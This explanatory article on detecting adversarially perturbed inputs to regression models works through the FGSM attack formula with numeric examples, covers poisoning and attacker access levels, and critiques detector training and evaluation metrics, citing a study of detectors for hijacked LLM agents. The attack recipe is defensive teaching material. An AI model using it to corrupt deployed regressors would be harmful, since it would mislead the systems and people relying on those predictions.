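# Detecting adversarially perturbed inputs to regression models with binary classifiers

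## What is an adversarial input to a regression model, and what is the detector asked to do?

A regression model, or regressor, takes a set of measured quantities, called features, and returns a number. Engineers use regressors to estimate how much a radio signal weakens between a mast and a phone, how much power a solar farm will deliver tomorrow, or how far a car should turn its wheels based on its front camera's picture. One complete set of features is a record. An adversarial input is a record that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, to push the regressor's output away from the truth. One defence is to put a binary classifier, here called the detector, in front of the regressor to label each incoming record as clean (as measured) or perturbed (deliberately altered). Judging a detector requires agreement on what counts as an adversarial input, which is less obvious for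 regressors than for models that sort things into categories.

### How wrong a regressor is

Researchers usually score a regressor by its mean squared error (MSE). *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) defines it for a single record as the squared difference between the true value and the prediction, and for a dataset as the average of those squares. Squaring gives large misses more weight. For example, misses of 1, 2 and 6 decibels give an MSE of (1 + 4 + 36)/3, or about 13.7, most of which comes from the 6-decibel miss. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, here about 3.7 decibels, and is in the same units as the prediction. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the regressor's MSE to the MSE of a baseline that always predicts the average of the true values. A perfect regressor scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and one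 under a strong attack can score well below 0.

All three measure distance from the true value. Some attack studies instead measure distance from the regressor's prediction before the attack. Both approaches appear in the regression papers reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025). For instance, mean absolute error is the average gap between the prediction after the attack and the true value, while "fooling error" is the average gap between the predictions before and after the attack. The two can differ a lot on the same record, as an example below shows.

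### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's access

Detectors target evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input record to a trained regressor whose weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the regressor itself is wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes, each with its own mitigations.

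In experiments with seven regressors and 26 datasets, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that adding only 4% of poisoned data doubled the MSE of most regressors. A detector that inspects incoming records can't help against poisoning, because the attack corrupts the regressor during training and leaves the incoming records unaltered. Some papers also use "poisoned" for test records that an attacker altered after training, but those are evasion attacks.

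Attackers also differ in what they know about the regressor. A white-box attacker knows its architecture, weights and training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, perhaps the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit records and see the predictions, but can still train a substitute model, attack that model, and submit the resulting records to the real regressor in the hope that they mislead it too.

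### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack that recurs most often in what follows, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They designed it for classifiers, but nothing in the formula depends on that:

x' = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the clean record, x' is the perturbed one, and the loss is the penalty the model was trained to minimise, typically squared error for a regressor. The gradient has one entry per feature, which gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, the perturbation size, in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker needs the gradient, which requires white-box access or a stand-in model, and the true target value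 or a guess at it, because the loss depends on that value.

For a linear regressor the effect is easy to derive. Let the prediction be f(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per feature, and let e = f(x) − y be the current error, where y is the true value. The loss is e², and its gradient with respect to x is 2e·w. The sign of the gradient for feature i is therefore sign(e)·sign(wᵢ), and FGSM moves that feature by ε·sign(e)·sign(wᵢ). Multiplying by the feature's weight gives a change in the prediction of ε·sign(e)·|wᵢ|. Every feature pushes the prediction the same way, and the pushes add up:

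f(x') = f(x) + sign(e)·ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

FGSM pushes a wrong prediction further in the direction of its existing error. The absolute error grows from |e| to |e| plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the prediction was exactly right, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that |e| plus ε times that sum is the largest absolute error an attacker can cause in a linear regressor by changing each feature by at most ε.

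A linear model with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and b = 10 predicts 2 − 2 + 2 + 10 = 12 for the clean record (1, 2, 4). If the true value is 11.5, the error is +0.5. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first and third features and lowers the second, whose weight is negative, which gives (1.1, 1.9, 4.1). The new prediction is 2.2 − 1.9 + 2.05 + 10 = 12.35. The prediction has risen by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, so the error has grown from 0.5 to 0.85 and the squared error has nearly tripled, from 0.25 to about 0.72. The fooling error for this record is only 0.35.

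This shift is modest with three features, but it grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a model has n features with an average absolute weight of m, the shift is ε·m·n, even though no single feature moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size moves the prediction much less because its effects mostly cancel. If each feature moved up or down by ε with equal probability, the typical shift would grow only with the square root of n. With 100 equally weighted features, FGSM moves the prediction about ten times as far as this random noise does.

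Good performance on clean records doesn't show that a model is robust, either. Ribeiro and Schön construct a regression problem with m features, each only weakly related to the target, in which the best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m. Its MSE on clean data is 1/m, and the sum of its absolute weights is √m. With 100 features, the MSE is 0.01 and the R² is 0.99, but an ε of 0.01 is enough to shift the prediction by 0.1, which equals the model's RMSE. As the number of features increases, the clean error falls towards zero while the attacked error, for a fixed ε, grows without limit.

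For a neural network, the formula is an approximation because FGSM treats the network as linear around the record. Where the network is nonlinear, the actual shift can be smaller than the predicted one.

### When has an attack succeeded?

In the best-known demonstration of FGSM on a classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to see, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon. The changed label shows that the attack worked, so researchers can measure the attack success rate as the percentage of inputs whose labels change.

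A regression model outputs a number, so an attacker has no class label to change. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) states, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." An attack on a classifier can shift the model's internal scores considerably without changing the predicted class if the record is far from the boundary between classes, whereas every small shift in a regressor's output changes the prediction a little. A designer also cannot simply require the output to stay constant under small changes to the input, as one might with a classifier. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out that a regressor's output must change when its input does. For example, a good model of signal loss must respond to small changes in distance.

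To count successful attacks, researchers have to choose how far a prediction must deviate and what to measure the deviation from. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) counts an attack as successful when the prediction moves at least a chosen distance θ from the prediction on the clean input. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which concerns models that read brain signals, requires the prediction to be above the true value by at least a chosen amount t, or below it by that amount if the attacker prefers.

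The two criteria can give opposite results for the same attack. If both tolerances are 0.5, the attack in the three-weight example fails by the fog criterion, because the prediction moved by only 0.35, but succeeds by the brain-signal criterion, because the prediction ended 0.85 above the truth. The prediction for the clean record was already 0.5 above the truth, so it would have met the brain-signal criterion without any attack. Two studies could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same regressor without either having made a mistake.

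This may be part of the reason why regressors get so little attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 distinct attacks in the 53 papers they reviewed on tabular data (data in rows and columns), and 58 of the 61 target classification. Their tables list only three attacks that apply to regression, one of which also handles classifiers, and all three assume white-box access. The reviewers suggest three possible explanations: regression datasets are scarcer, adversarial threats arise less often in regression settings, and classification is an easier problem to work on. The second is the shakiest, since it is hard to know how often people attack regressors if hardly anyone studies it. The reviewers searched for new attacks on tabular data and left out papers mainly about defences, so their count excludes work on camera images and does not directly measure how rare detectors are. Seven years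 earlier, *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* had already remarked on how little work there was on regression.

### Perturbed records and harmful ones

When an attack's success is a matter of degree, an attacker can alter a record without causing a large error in the regressor's prediction. Chernikova and colleagues attacked a network that predicts steering angles, using 100 camera images and an attack that balances the size of the alteration against the error it causes. For each image, they divided the squared error after the attack by the squared error before it. The median ratio was 2.43. At the 10th percentile it was 1.19, so the attack had little effect, while at the 90th it was 20.88, and the maximum was 69.

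Even these ratios can mislead, because a tiny clean error makes the ratio large. If the prediction in the three-weight example had started only 0.05 above the truth, the same attack would have raised the error to 0.40 and multiplied the squared error by 64. The attacked prediction would still have been closer to the truth than it was in the original example.

A perturbation can even make a prediction more accurate. Suppose the attacker in that example believes the true value is 12.5 when it is 11.5. FGSM then pushes the prediction down from 12 to 11.65, which shrinks the error from 0.5 to 0.15, so the record is perturbed but not harmful.

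Researchers usually train detectors to predict whether an input was perturbed, rather than whether the perturbation is harmful. For example, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, ran FGSM against a regressor on simulated data from 5G wireless networks and used binary classifiers to identify the distorted data. Researchers who run the attack know which records they altered and can label them without extra work, whereas labelling harm would require a true value for every record and a justified error tolerance. One can also argue that tampering matters in itself, because an attacker whose first attempt did no damage may well try again. However, the detector's score may not reflect the size of the regressor's error. A detector can correctly flag a perturbed record that would have done no harm, and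 correctly pass an unperturbed record on which the regressor makes a large error.

### What happens to each record

In use, the detector first gives each record a score. The system flags the record if the score is above a chosen threshold and otherwise passes it to the regressor. For a flagged record, the system needs a fallback, such as a new measurement or the last record it accepted. The detector has to work without the true value, because that is what the regressor is used to predict.

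There are four possible outcomes. If the record is perturbed and the detector flags it, the attacker's numbers never reach the regressor, and the result is as accurate as the fallback. If the record is perturbed and the detector passes it, the regressor uses the attacker's numbers, and its prediction may shift by anything from zero to the full amount the attacker wanted. If the record is clean and the detector passes it, the regressor performs as it would without a detector. If the record is clean and the detector flags it, the system discards a good measurement and uses the fallback, which can happen even when there is no attacker.

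## How is a binary classifier trained to recognise perturbed inputs?

The most direct way to build a detector is to attack the regressor by altering some records, label those records, and fit a classifier that separates them from the clean ones. The alternative is to fit a model to clean records only and flag any that look unlike them.

### The supervised recipe

The developer has to train the regressor and freeze its weights first, because the perturbations depend on those weights. For example, if retraining changes a linear regressor's weight from slightly positive to slightly negative, FGSM moves that feature in the opposite direction, and the detector's training examples are out of date.

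Next, the developer sets aside records that the regressor has not trained on. A regressor usually fits its training records more closely than new ones, and FGSM takes its direction from the sign of the error, so perturbed training records may not be typical of what an attacker would produce later. Legashev and colleagues divided their 105,842 simulated 5G records into 40% for training the regressor, 40% for the attack and 20% for testing. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) instead reused the images on which they had trained the protected model, an image classifier. They perturbed every image, which gave the detector a balanced training set twice the size of the original. Reuse saves data, but the protected model may behave differently on images it has already seen.

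Legashev and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear regression, then copied its weights into a neural network with a single linear layer so that standard software could compute the gradients for the attack. The attack also needs a target value for each record, and the developer has to use the measured value, which historical records usually include. *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (Gong, Wang and Ku, 2017) describes a version of FGSM for image classifiers that uses the predicted label instead of the true one. With a regressor trained on squared error, using the prediction as the target would set every error to zero, so FGSM would leave every record unchanged.

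The developer then labels the clean records 0 and the perturbed ones 1, and fits the classifier, often on equal numbers of each. After such balanced training, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a record is perturbed, but only if half of the records in use are perturbed too. If one record in a hundred is perturbed in use, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

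Many classifiers flag any input that scores above 0.5 by default. A developer who can tolerate one false alarm per hundred clean records could instead score 2,000 clean records that the classifier was not trained on, and set the threshold so that 20 of them exceed it. A flexible classifier is overconfident about its training data, so it would score clean training records too low. A threshold based on those scores would also be too low, and more than 1% of new clean records would exceed it. Legashev and colleagues do not say how they chose their threshold.

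The clean records should also come from the system where the detector will be used. In particle physics, *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained only on simulated events, some clean and some perturbed, then run on real events, which were all treated as clean. Even with the confidence threshold above 0.8, around 80% of clean events passed, but the detector flagged some of the real events. The same caution applies to the 5G data, since every record came from a simulator.

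Finally, the developer perturbs some of the untouched test records and measures how well the detector separates them from clean ones.

### Leaks between training and test

A test shows how a detector will do on new records only if the detector has not seen the test records in training. This is easy to get wrong with perturbed data, because every perturbed record is almost identical to the clean record it was made from. If the developer perturbs the records first, pools the clean and perturbed versions and then splits the pool at random, many pairs will have one record in the training set and the other in the test set.

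The resulting bias can lower or raise the detector's measured accuracy. A detector that copies the label of the most similar training record will miss an attack if the perturbed test record has its clean twin in the training set, and will raise a false alarm if a clean test record has its perturbed twin there, so it can do worse than chance. A more flexible detector may learn the shift that the attack usually adds. Undoing that shift on a perturbed test record then gives an exact match to a clean training record, which is strong evidence of an attack. In use, there would be no such match, because an attacker would alter fresh measurements.

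The solution is to split the clean records first and then perturb each part separately, as Gong and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues did. The test set of Metzen and colleagues contained each test image and its perturbed version, and the detector scored the two independently. Neither version was in the training set, so there was no leak. Because the same images appear in both classes, the detector can't succeed by exploiting an unrelated difference between two groups of images.

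*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) never includes both a text and its perturbed version in the evaluation data. It splits the successful attacks in half and takes the perturbed texts from one half and the clean originals from the other. This makes the test records more independent of each other, but the clean and perturbed classes then consist of different texts. The study also strips line-break tags from some datasets so that models can't tell groups of texts apart by their formatting. Sensor data can contain similar clues. If a sensor reports two decimal places and the attack adds ten more, a detector could score well just by picking up the extra digits.

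Splitting the data before perturbing it does not prevent very similar clean records from ending up in both training and testing. In the simulated city of Legashev and colleagues, users stand 37 cm apart, so neighbours will often have nearly the same distance, signal angles and arrival time. If the split was random, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) that a test user with four adjacent users in the dataset has at least one of them in the 40% used for the attack. The detector can then learn from the neighbours what a clean record from that spot looks like. It might do worse on a street with no training records. The paper does not say whether the split kept neighbours, or twins, together. Assigning whole streets or blocks to either training or testing would show how much this matters.

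Time series have the same problem, because consecutive windows of readings can overlap almost completely. Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, protected models that forecast the output of a solar plant in Brazil. They trained the forecasting models on data from December 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on July and August, so training and test windows could overlap only at the boundary.

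Leaks can also affect the choice of a classifier's settings. Legashev and colleagues used GridSearchCV, which tries every combination of settings from a list and compares them by cross-validation. Cross-validation repeatedly splits the training data and tests on the part left out. If these splits separate twins or neighbours, the search may favour settings that benefit from the leak.

### How gradient-boosted trees score a record

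The three classifiers in the 5G study, LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, are libraries for gradient-boosted decision trees. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) describes the basic structure. A tree first tests one feature of a record, such as whether its value is less than 5. The result sends the record left or right to another test, until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output value. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees.

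Boosting builds the trees one after another, and fits each to the error that the previous ones have left. Suppose half the training records are perturbed. Before the first tree, every record has a score of 0, which the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

turns into a probability of 0.5. The remaining error is the label minus the probability, so it is +0.5 for a perturbed record and −0.5 for a clean one. The algorithm searches for tests that group together records with similar errors. Say that one leaf of the first tree ends up with eight perturbed records and two clean ones. Their errors add up to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. Leaving aside the penalties that libraries add to prevent overfitting, the leaf's value is this total divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the ten records, or 3/2.5 = 1.2.

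The algorithm multiplies this value by a learning rate, here 0.1, and adds the resulting 0.12 to the score of all ten records. This raises their probability from 0.50 to 0.53. The second tree fits the new errors, which are 0.47 for the perturbed records and −0.53 for the clean ones. If the ten records stayed in one leaf, the second tree would raise their probability to about 0.56, and later trees would bring it close to 0.8, the share of the records that are perturbed. Later trees usually divide the group further using other features, and the sum of several hundred trees may separate the eight perturbed records from the two clean ones. Each test in a tree compares one feature with a cut-off, so a perturbation changes the tree's output only if it moves at least one feature across a cut-off.

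The three libraries grow their trees differently. By default, XGBoost splits the nodes at one depth before moving on to the next, up to a maximum depth. LightGBM splits the leaf where a split would reduce the loss most, so its trees can be lopsided, with long branches where the data require fine distinctions. The main limit on their size is the number of leaves. CatBoost applies the same test at every node of a level, so a tree of depth 4 uses four tests and has 16 leaves.

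Legashev and colleagues report using 500 trees for LightGBM, with at most 20 leaves each and a maximum depth of 20. The depth limit had no effect, because a tree with 20 leaves can't be more than 19 levels deep. They used 500 trees for XGBoost but 100 for CatBoost, with a depth of 4 and a learning rate of 0.02. They list no learning rate for the other two models, but the default is usually 0.1 for LightGBM and 0.3 for XGBoost. If those defaults applied, CatBoost made far fewer and smaller corrections during training, and any gap between its results and the others' may come from that rather than from the shape of its trees.

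### What the detector takes as input

The simplest input to the classifier is the record itself. The boosted trees in the 5G study took tables of network features as input, and the detector of Gong and colleagues took the pixels of an image. Once the perturbed training records exist, this kind of detector needs nothing from the regressor, so it can run in front of any model.

Metzen and colleagues instead attached a small detector network to one layer of the protected classifier. The detector's input was that layer's activations, the intermediate numbers the classifier computes before its output. A tiny change to the pixels may produce a clearer pattern in the activations. On small images, a middle layer worked best against FGSM and its iterative version, while a later layer worked best against DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. This approach requires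 access to the protected model, which must also have hidden layers. The linear regressor in the 5G study has none, so this kind of detector could not be used with it. *FeatureLens* (2025), which concerns images, describes input-based detectors as easier to interpret and more general, and model-based ones as more accurate.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early design that builds the detector into the protected model. A classifier is given an extra class and trained to assign adversarial inputs to it. A regressor has no classes, so it would need a second output instead. Grosse and colleagues also tried statistical tests that compare a batch of inputs with the training data. These tests often needed about 50 inputs, and they can show that a batch contains adversarial inputs but not which ones, so they can't be used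 to decide whether to pass a single record to a regressor.

Summary features are a further option. The solar plant studied by Santana and colleagues reports its output every 15 minutes, and the forecasting model takes a window of recent readings. For each window, they computed eleven features:

- the minimum, mean, median, maximum and standard deviation
- the ratios of the mean and of the minimum to the maximum
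- entropy, which measures irregularity, and correlation
- the Hurst exponent and detrended fluctuation analysis, both of which measure how far past movements tend to persist

An attack can change some of these summaries and leave others unchanged. For example, if the readings 10, 12, 14 and 16 become 11, 11, 15 and 15, the mean is still 13, but a steady rise has become one sudden jump. Summaries simplify the detector's task because it only has to consider eleven numbers, however long the window is, but it can't recognise an alteration that leaves all eleven unchanged. *FeatureLens* applies the same idea to images and passes summary features to several classifiers, including XGBoost.

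*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source Python library that implements both raw-input and activation detectors. For BinaryInputDetector, the user supplies a neural network as the detector and calls a "fit" function with clean records labelled 0 and perturbed records labelled 1. A "detect" function then returns the network's outputs and a yes-or-no decision for each record. BinaryActivationDetector works the same way but trains on the activations from one layer of the protected model, so the user also supplies that model and the layer's name or number.

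The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's current documentation for *art.defences.detector.evasion* specifies that both detectors are neural-network classifiers, so boosted trees do not fit the interface directly. BinaryInputDetector does not use the protected model, so that model can be a regressor. BinaryActivationDetector requires the protected model to be a neural-network classifier as well, so a developer would have to adapt it for a regressor. Neither "fit" function has an option for generating attacks or keeping twins together, so the user must do both beforehand.

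### Detectors that train only on clean records

A one-class detector can be trained without perturbed examples. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes two tasks. Novelty detection looks for unusual new records after training on data free of outliers, while in outlier detection the training data contain outliers. A detector trained on clean records does novelty detection, so it depends on those records actually being clean. Santana and colleagues tried two algorithms for their solar windows.

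A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training records. It usually measures the similarity between two records with a radial basis function, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The algorithm scores a new record by multiplying the record's similarity to each training record by a weight and adding up the results. Many of the weights are normally zero. If the total is below a cut-off, the algorithm flags the record. The user has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and according to scikit-learn there is no exact formula for this choice.

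The other main setting, ν (nu), is an upper bound on the share of training records that fall outside the boundary. The bound holds because the weights of the n training records add up to 1, none can exceed 1/(νn), and every record outside the boundary gets this maximum. If k records are outside, their weights alone add up to k/(νn). This can't be more than 1, so k is at most νn. With 1,000 clean training records and ν = 0.1, at most 100 can be outside.

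An older edition of the scikit-learn guide describes ν as the probability that a new but regular record falls outside the boundary. This is only approximate, because ν limits the share of training records that fall outside, and new clean records may do so more often if conditions have changed. Santana and colleagues tried values of ν from 0.1 to 0.4, so even the lowest allowed the boundary to exclude up to a tenth of the clean training windows.

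The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a record with the density around its neighbours. The algorithm finds the record's k nearest neighbours in the training data, estimates a density from the distances to them, and divides the neighbours' average density by the record's own. For example, if a record is on average 2 units from its neighbours and they are on average 0.5 units from theirs, the densities are 1/2 and 1/0.5, so the factor is 4, ignoring a smoothing step. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher one suggests an outlier. A small k makes the estimate more sensitive to a few chance gaps in the data, while a large k can blur small clusters of normal records into their surroundings. Santana and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 45.

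The cut-off for this factor depends on the contamination setting, the share of training records that the user expects to be abnormal. Santana and colleagues used 0.00025 and 0.0005. With 10,000 training windows, 0.0005 puts about five of them beyond the cut-off, whereas a one-class support vector machine with ν = 0.1 can leave out up to 1,000. The two algorithms therefore had very different allowances for false alarms, which makes them harder to compare. Developers need fresh clean records to check the actual false alarm rate of the local outlier factor. According to scikit-learn's documentation, its novelty version is for new data only, because a training record would count as its own nearest neighbour.

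### What each approach assumes about the attack

A supervised detector relies on the real attack resembling the one the developer trained it on in method, perturbation size and the regressor that supplied the gradients. If the attacks are similar enough, the detector can pick up a small, consistent shift even when every perturbed record stays within the normal range. But it can miss a different attack while still doing well on its own test set, so the developer may get no warning.

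A one-class detector relies on perturbed records looking unusual and future clean records looking normal, however the attacker computes the perturbation. A small perturbation can leave a record too close to its normal neighbours to look unusual. Ordinary change can also make clean records look unusual. For example, weather that is absent from the training months could trigger false alarms at a solar plant.

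One-class detectors may also depend partly on the attack. Santana and colleagues fitted theirs without perturbed windows, but compared values of ν, k and contamination by their F1 scores on data that included FGSM attacks. A developer with no attack examples would have to choose these settings from the false alarm rate on clean records, which doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch.

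## Which metrics are used to compare detectors, and what does each hide?

Santana and colleagues chose their detector settings by F1, one of half a dozen scores in common use. Most of these scores summarise the same four counts, and each leaves out some information, so two detectors with equal scores can behave very differently in use.

### Four counts and the scores built on them

Suppose a test set contains 200 perturbed records and 800 clean ones, and a detector produces these invented counts:

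| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion table. The usual scores follow from it:

- Accuracy is the share of all records that the detector labels correctly, (160 + 720)/1,000 = 88%.
- Attack recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of perturbed records that it flags, 160/200 = 80%.
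- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean records that it flags, 80/800 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged records that are in fact perturbed, 160/240 = 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2 × 160/(2 × 160 + 80 + 40) = 0.73.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of perturbed records flagged and the share of clean records passed, (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%.

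The detector's 88% accuracy is only 8 percentage points higher than the 80% that a detector would score on this test set by passing every record. F1 leaves out the 720 clean records that the detector passed correctly, so it reflects false alarms only relative to the number of attacks caught.

Precision, recall and F1 treat the perturbed class as the one to find, but the same formulas work for the clean class. Of the 760 records that the detector passed as clean, 720 were clean, a precision of 95%. Its recall for clean records is 90% and its F1 is 0.92. A macro average is the plain average of the two classes' scores. The macro precision is 81%, the macro recall is 85% (always the same as balanced accuracy) and the macro F1 is 0.83. The macro F1 is well above the attack F1 of 0.73 because the clean class, which is easier, counts for half of the average.

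### Missed attacks or rejected clean data?

A more serious limitation of macro averages is that they can hide whether a detector tends to miss perturbed records or flag clean ones. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 1,000 perturbed and 1,000 clean records. Detector A flags 800 of the perturbed records and 20 of the clean ones, while detector B flags 980 and 200. Their macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 are identical.

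| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack recall | 80% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 20% |
| Precision | 98% | 83% |
| F1 for attacks | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Macro precision | 90% | 90% |
| Macro recall | 89% | 89% |
| Macro F1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Detector A misses a fifth of the attacks, while detector B rejects a fifth of the good measurements. Their macro averages are identical because B makes the same mistakes as A with the two classes swapped, and macro averaging gives both classes equal weight. On a balanced test set, a macro precision above the macro recall (here 90.3% against 89.0%) shows that one kind of error is more common than the other, but not which kind. The published scores for the 5G detectors have this ambiguity.

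Accuracy on a balanced test set has the same problem, since it equals balanced accuracy there, but it is still a common headline figure. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) leads with it to compare detectors for image classifiers, using equal counts of clean and perturbed images, judging by its reported numbers. Two of its baselines are the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of clean training images, and feature squeezing, which checks whether the prediction changes when the image is smoothed. Against the Square attack, their accuracies are 89.2% and 88.5%. Their recalls on attacked images are 91.2% and 98.2%, so their false alarm rates are about 13% and 21% if the set is balanced. The nearly equal accuracies hide that the Mahalanobis detector misses nearly five times as many attacks, while feature squeezing raises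 over 60% more false alarms.

### Rare attacks and precision

Attack recall and the false alarm rate each concern one class only, so they stay the same when attacks become rarer, provided that the records within each class stay similar. Precision mixes the classes. If s is the attack share, r the attack recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = r·s / (r·s + f·(1 − s))

For a detector with 98% recall and 2% false alarms, 100,000 records would give the following results:

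| Attack share | Perturbed records flagged | Clean records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

Accuracy is 98% in every row. When 0.1% of inputs are perturbed, a detector that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%. For half of the flagged inputs to actually be perturbed at that share, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

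Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a network intrusion detector needs a low false alarm rate as well as high recall. Erbacher finds that the false alarm rates of newer machine-learning systems are only slightly lower than those of the data-mining systems of Axelsson's time.

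*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives a recent example from a different task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked attacked runs above other runs fairly well. But when 2% of runs were attacked and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of those, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

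The same study found that the kind of unattacked run mattered about as much as the attack share. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of "hard negatives". With attacks still at 2%, precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A detector for a solar forecasting model could have a similar problem if its clean test records came from settled weather and it was then used during a stormy month.

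*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare attacks, but warns that they can mislead when the test set contains an inflated share of attacks. In that case it recommends the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's decisions when both are coded as 0 and 1. A perfect detector scores 1 and random flagging scores about 0. But this coefficient also depends on the share of attacks. For the detector with 98% recall and 2% false alarms, it falls from 0.96 at a 50% share to 0.56 at 1% and 0.21 at 0.1%. It also stays the same when the two classes are swapped, so it has the same ambiguity as the macro averages. Reporting recall and the false alarm rate is more useful than adding another single score, because readers can use them to calculate precision for any attack share.

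### High scores for useless detectors

A test set with too many attacks can also make a detector with many false alarms look good. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on the activations of an image classifier. In their test with six attacks combined on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached 95% accuracy but flagged 34% of the clean images. The test set held about 26,600 perturbed images and only 3,600 clean ones, so flagging every image would have given 88% accuracy. The balanced accuracy was 82%. If attacks made up 1% of the images in use, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

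F1 gives especially high scores to detectors that flag everything. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attack share s, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). That is 0.67 when half the records are perturbed and 0.75 when 60% are. A detector with an F1 of 0.70 on a test set with a 60% attack share therefore scores worse than one that flags every record.

Choosing F1 over accuracy can reverse a published ranking, because a detector can get a high F1 by flagging everything. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests detectors for models that answer questions about images, using 100 clean and 100 perturbed images at a time. One simple baseline, built with medical images and tested on everyday ones, flagged all 200 images when tested against a method called M-Attack. Its recall was 100%, its precision 50% and its F1 0.67.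 On the same images, a competing detector, PIP, caught 34 of the attacks and flagged about 2 clean images, for an F1 of 0.50. PIP was nevertheless more accurate, at 66% against the baseline's 50%. Similarly, in Kaul and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the Mahalanobis detector flagged everything and still had a higher F1 than feature squeezing against the AdvAD attack (0.66 to 0.52).

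### The ROC curve and the area under it

All of these metrics depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots attack recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) reduces the plot to one number. As Eniser and colleagues explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose four clean records score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four perturbed ones score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The perturbed record has the higher score in 13 of the 16 clean-perturbed pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random scores would give about 0.5.

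The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the attack share or the choice of threshold. But it gives equal weight to all false alarm rates, including those that no operator would accept. Two detectors with an AUC of 0.90 can therefore perform very differently at a low false alarm rate. Suppose the first catches 80% of attacks with no false alarms, and its recall then rises linearly to 100% at a false alarm rate of 100%. The second catches no attacks at a false alarm rate of zero, and its recall rises linearly to 100% at a false alarm rate of 20%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches 5%.

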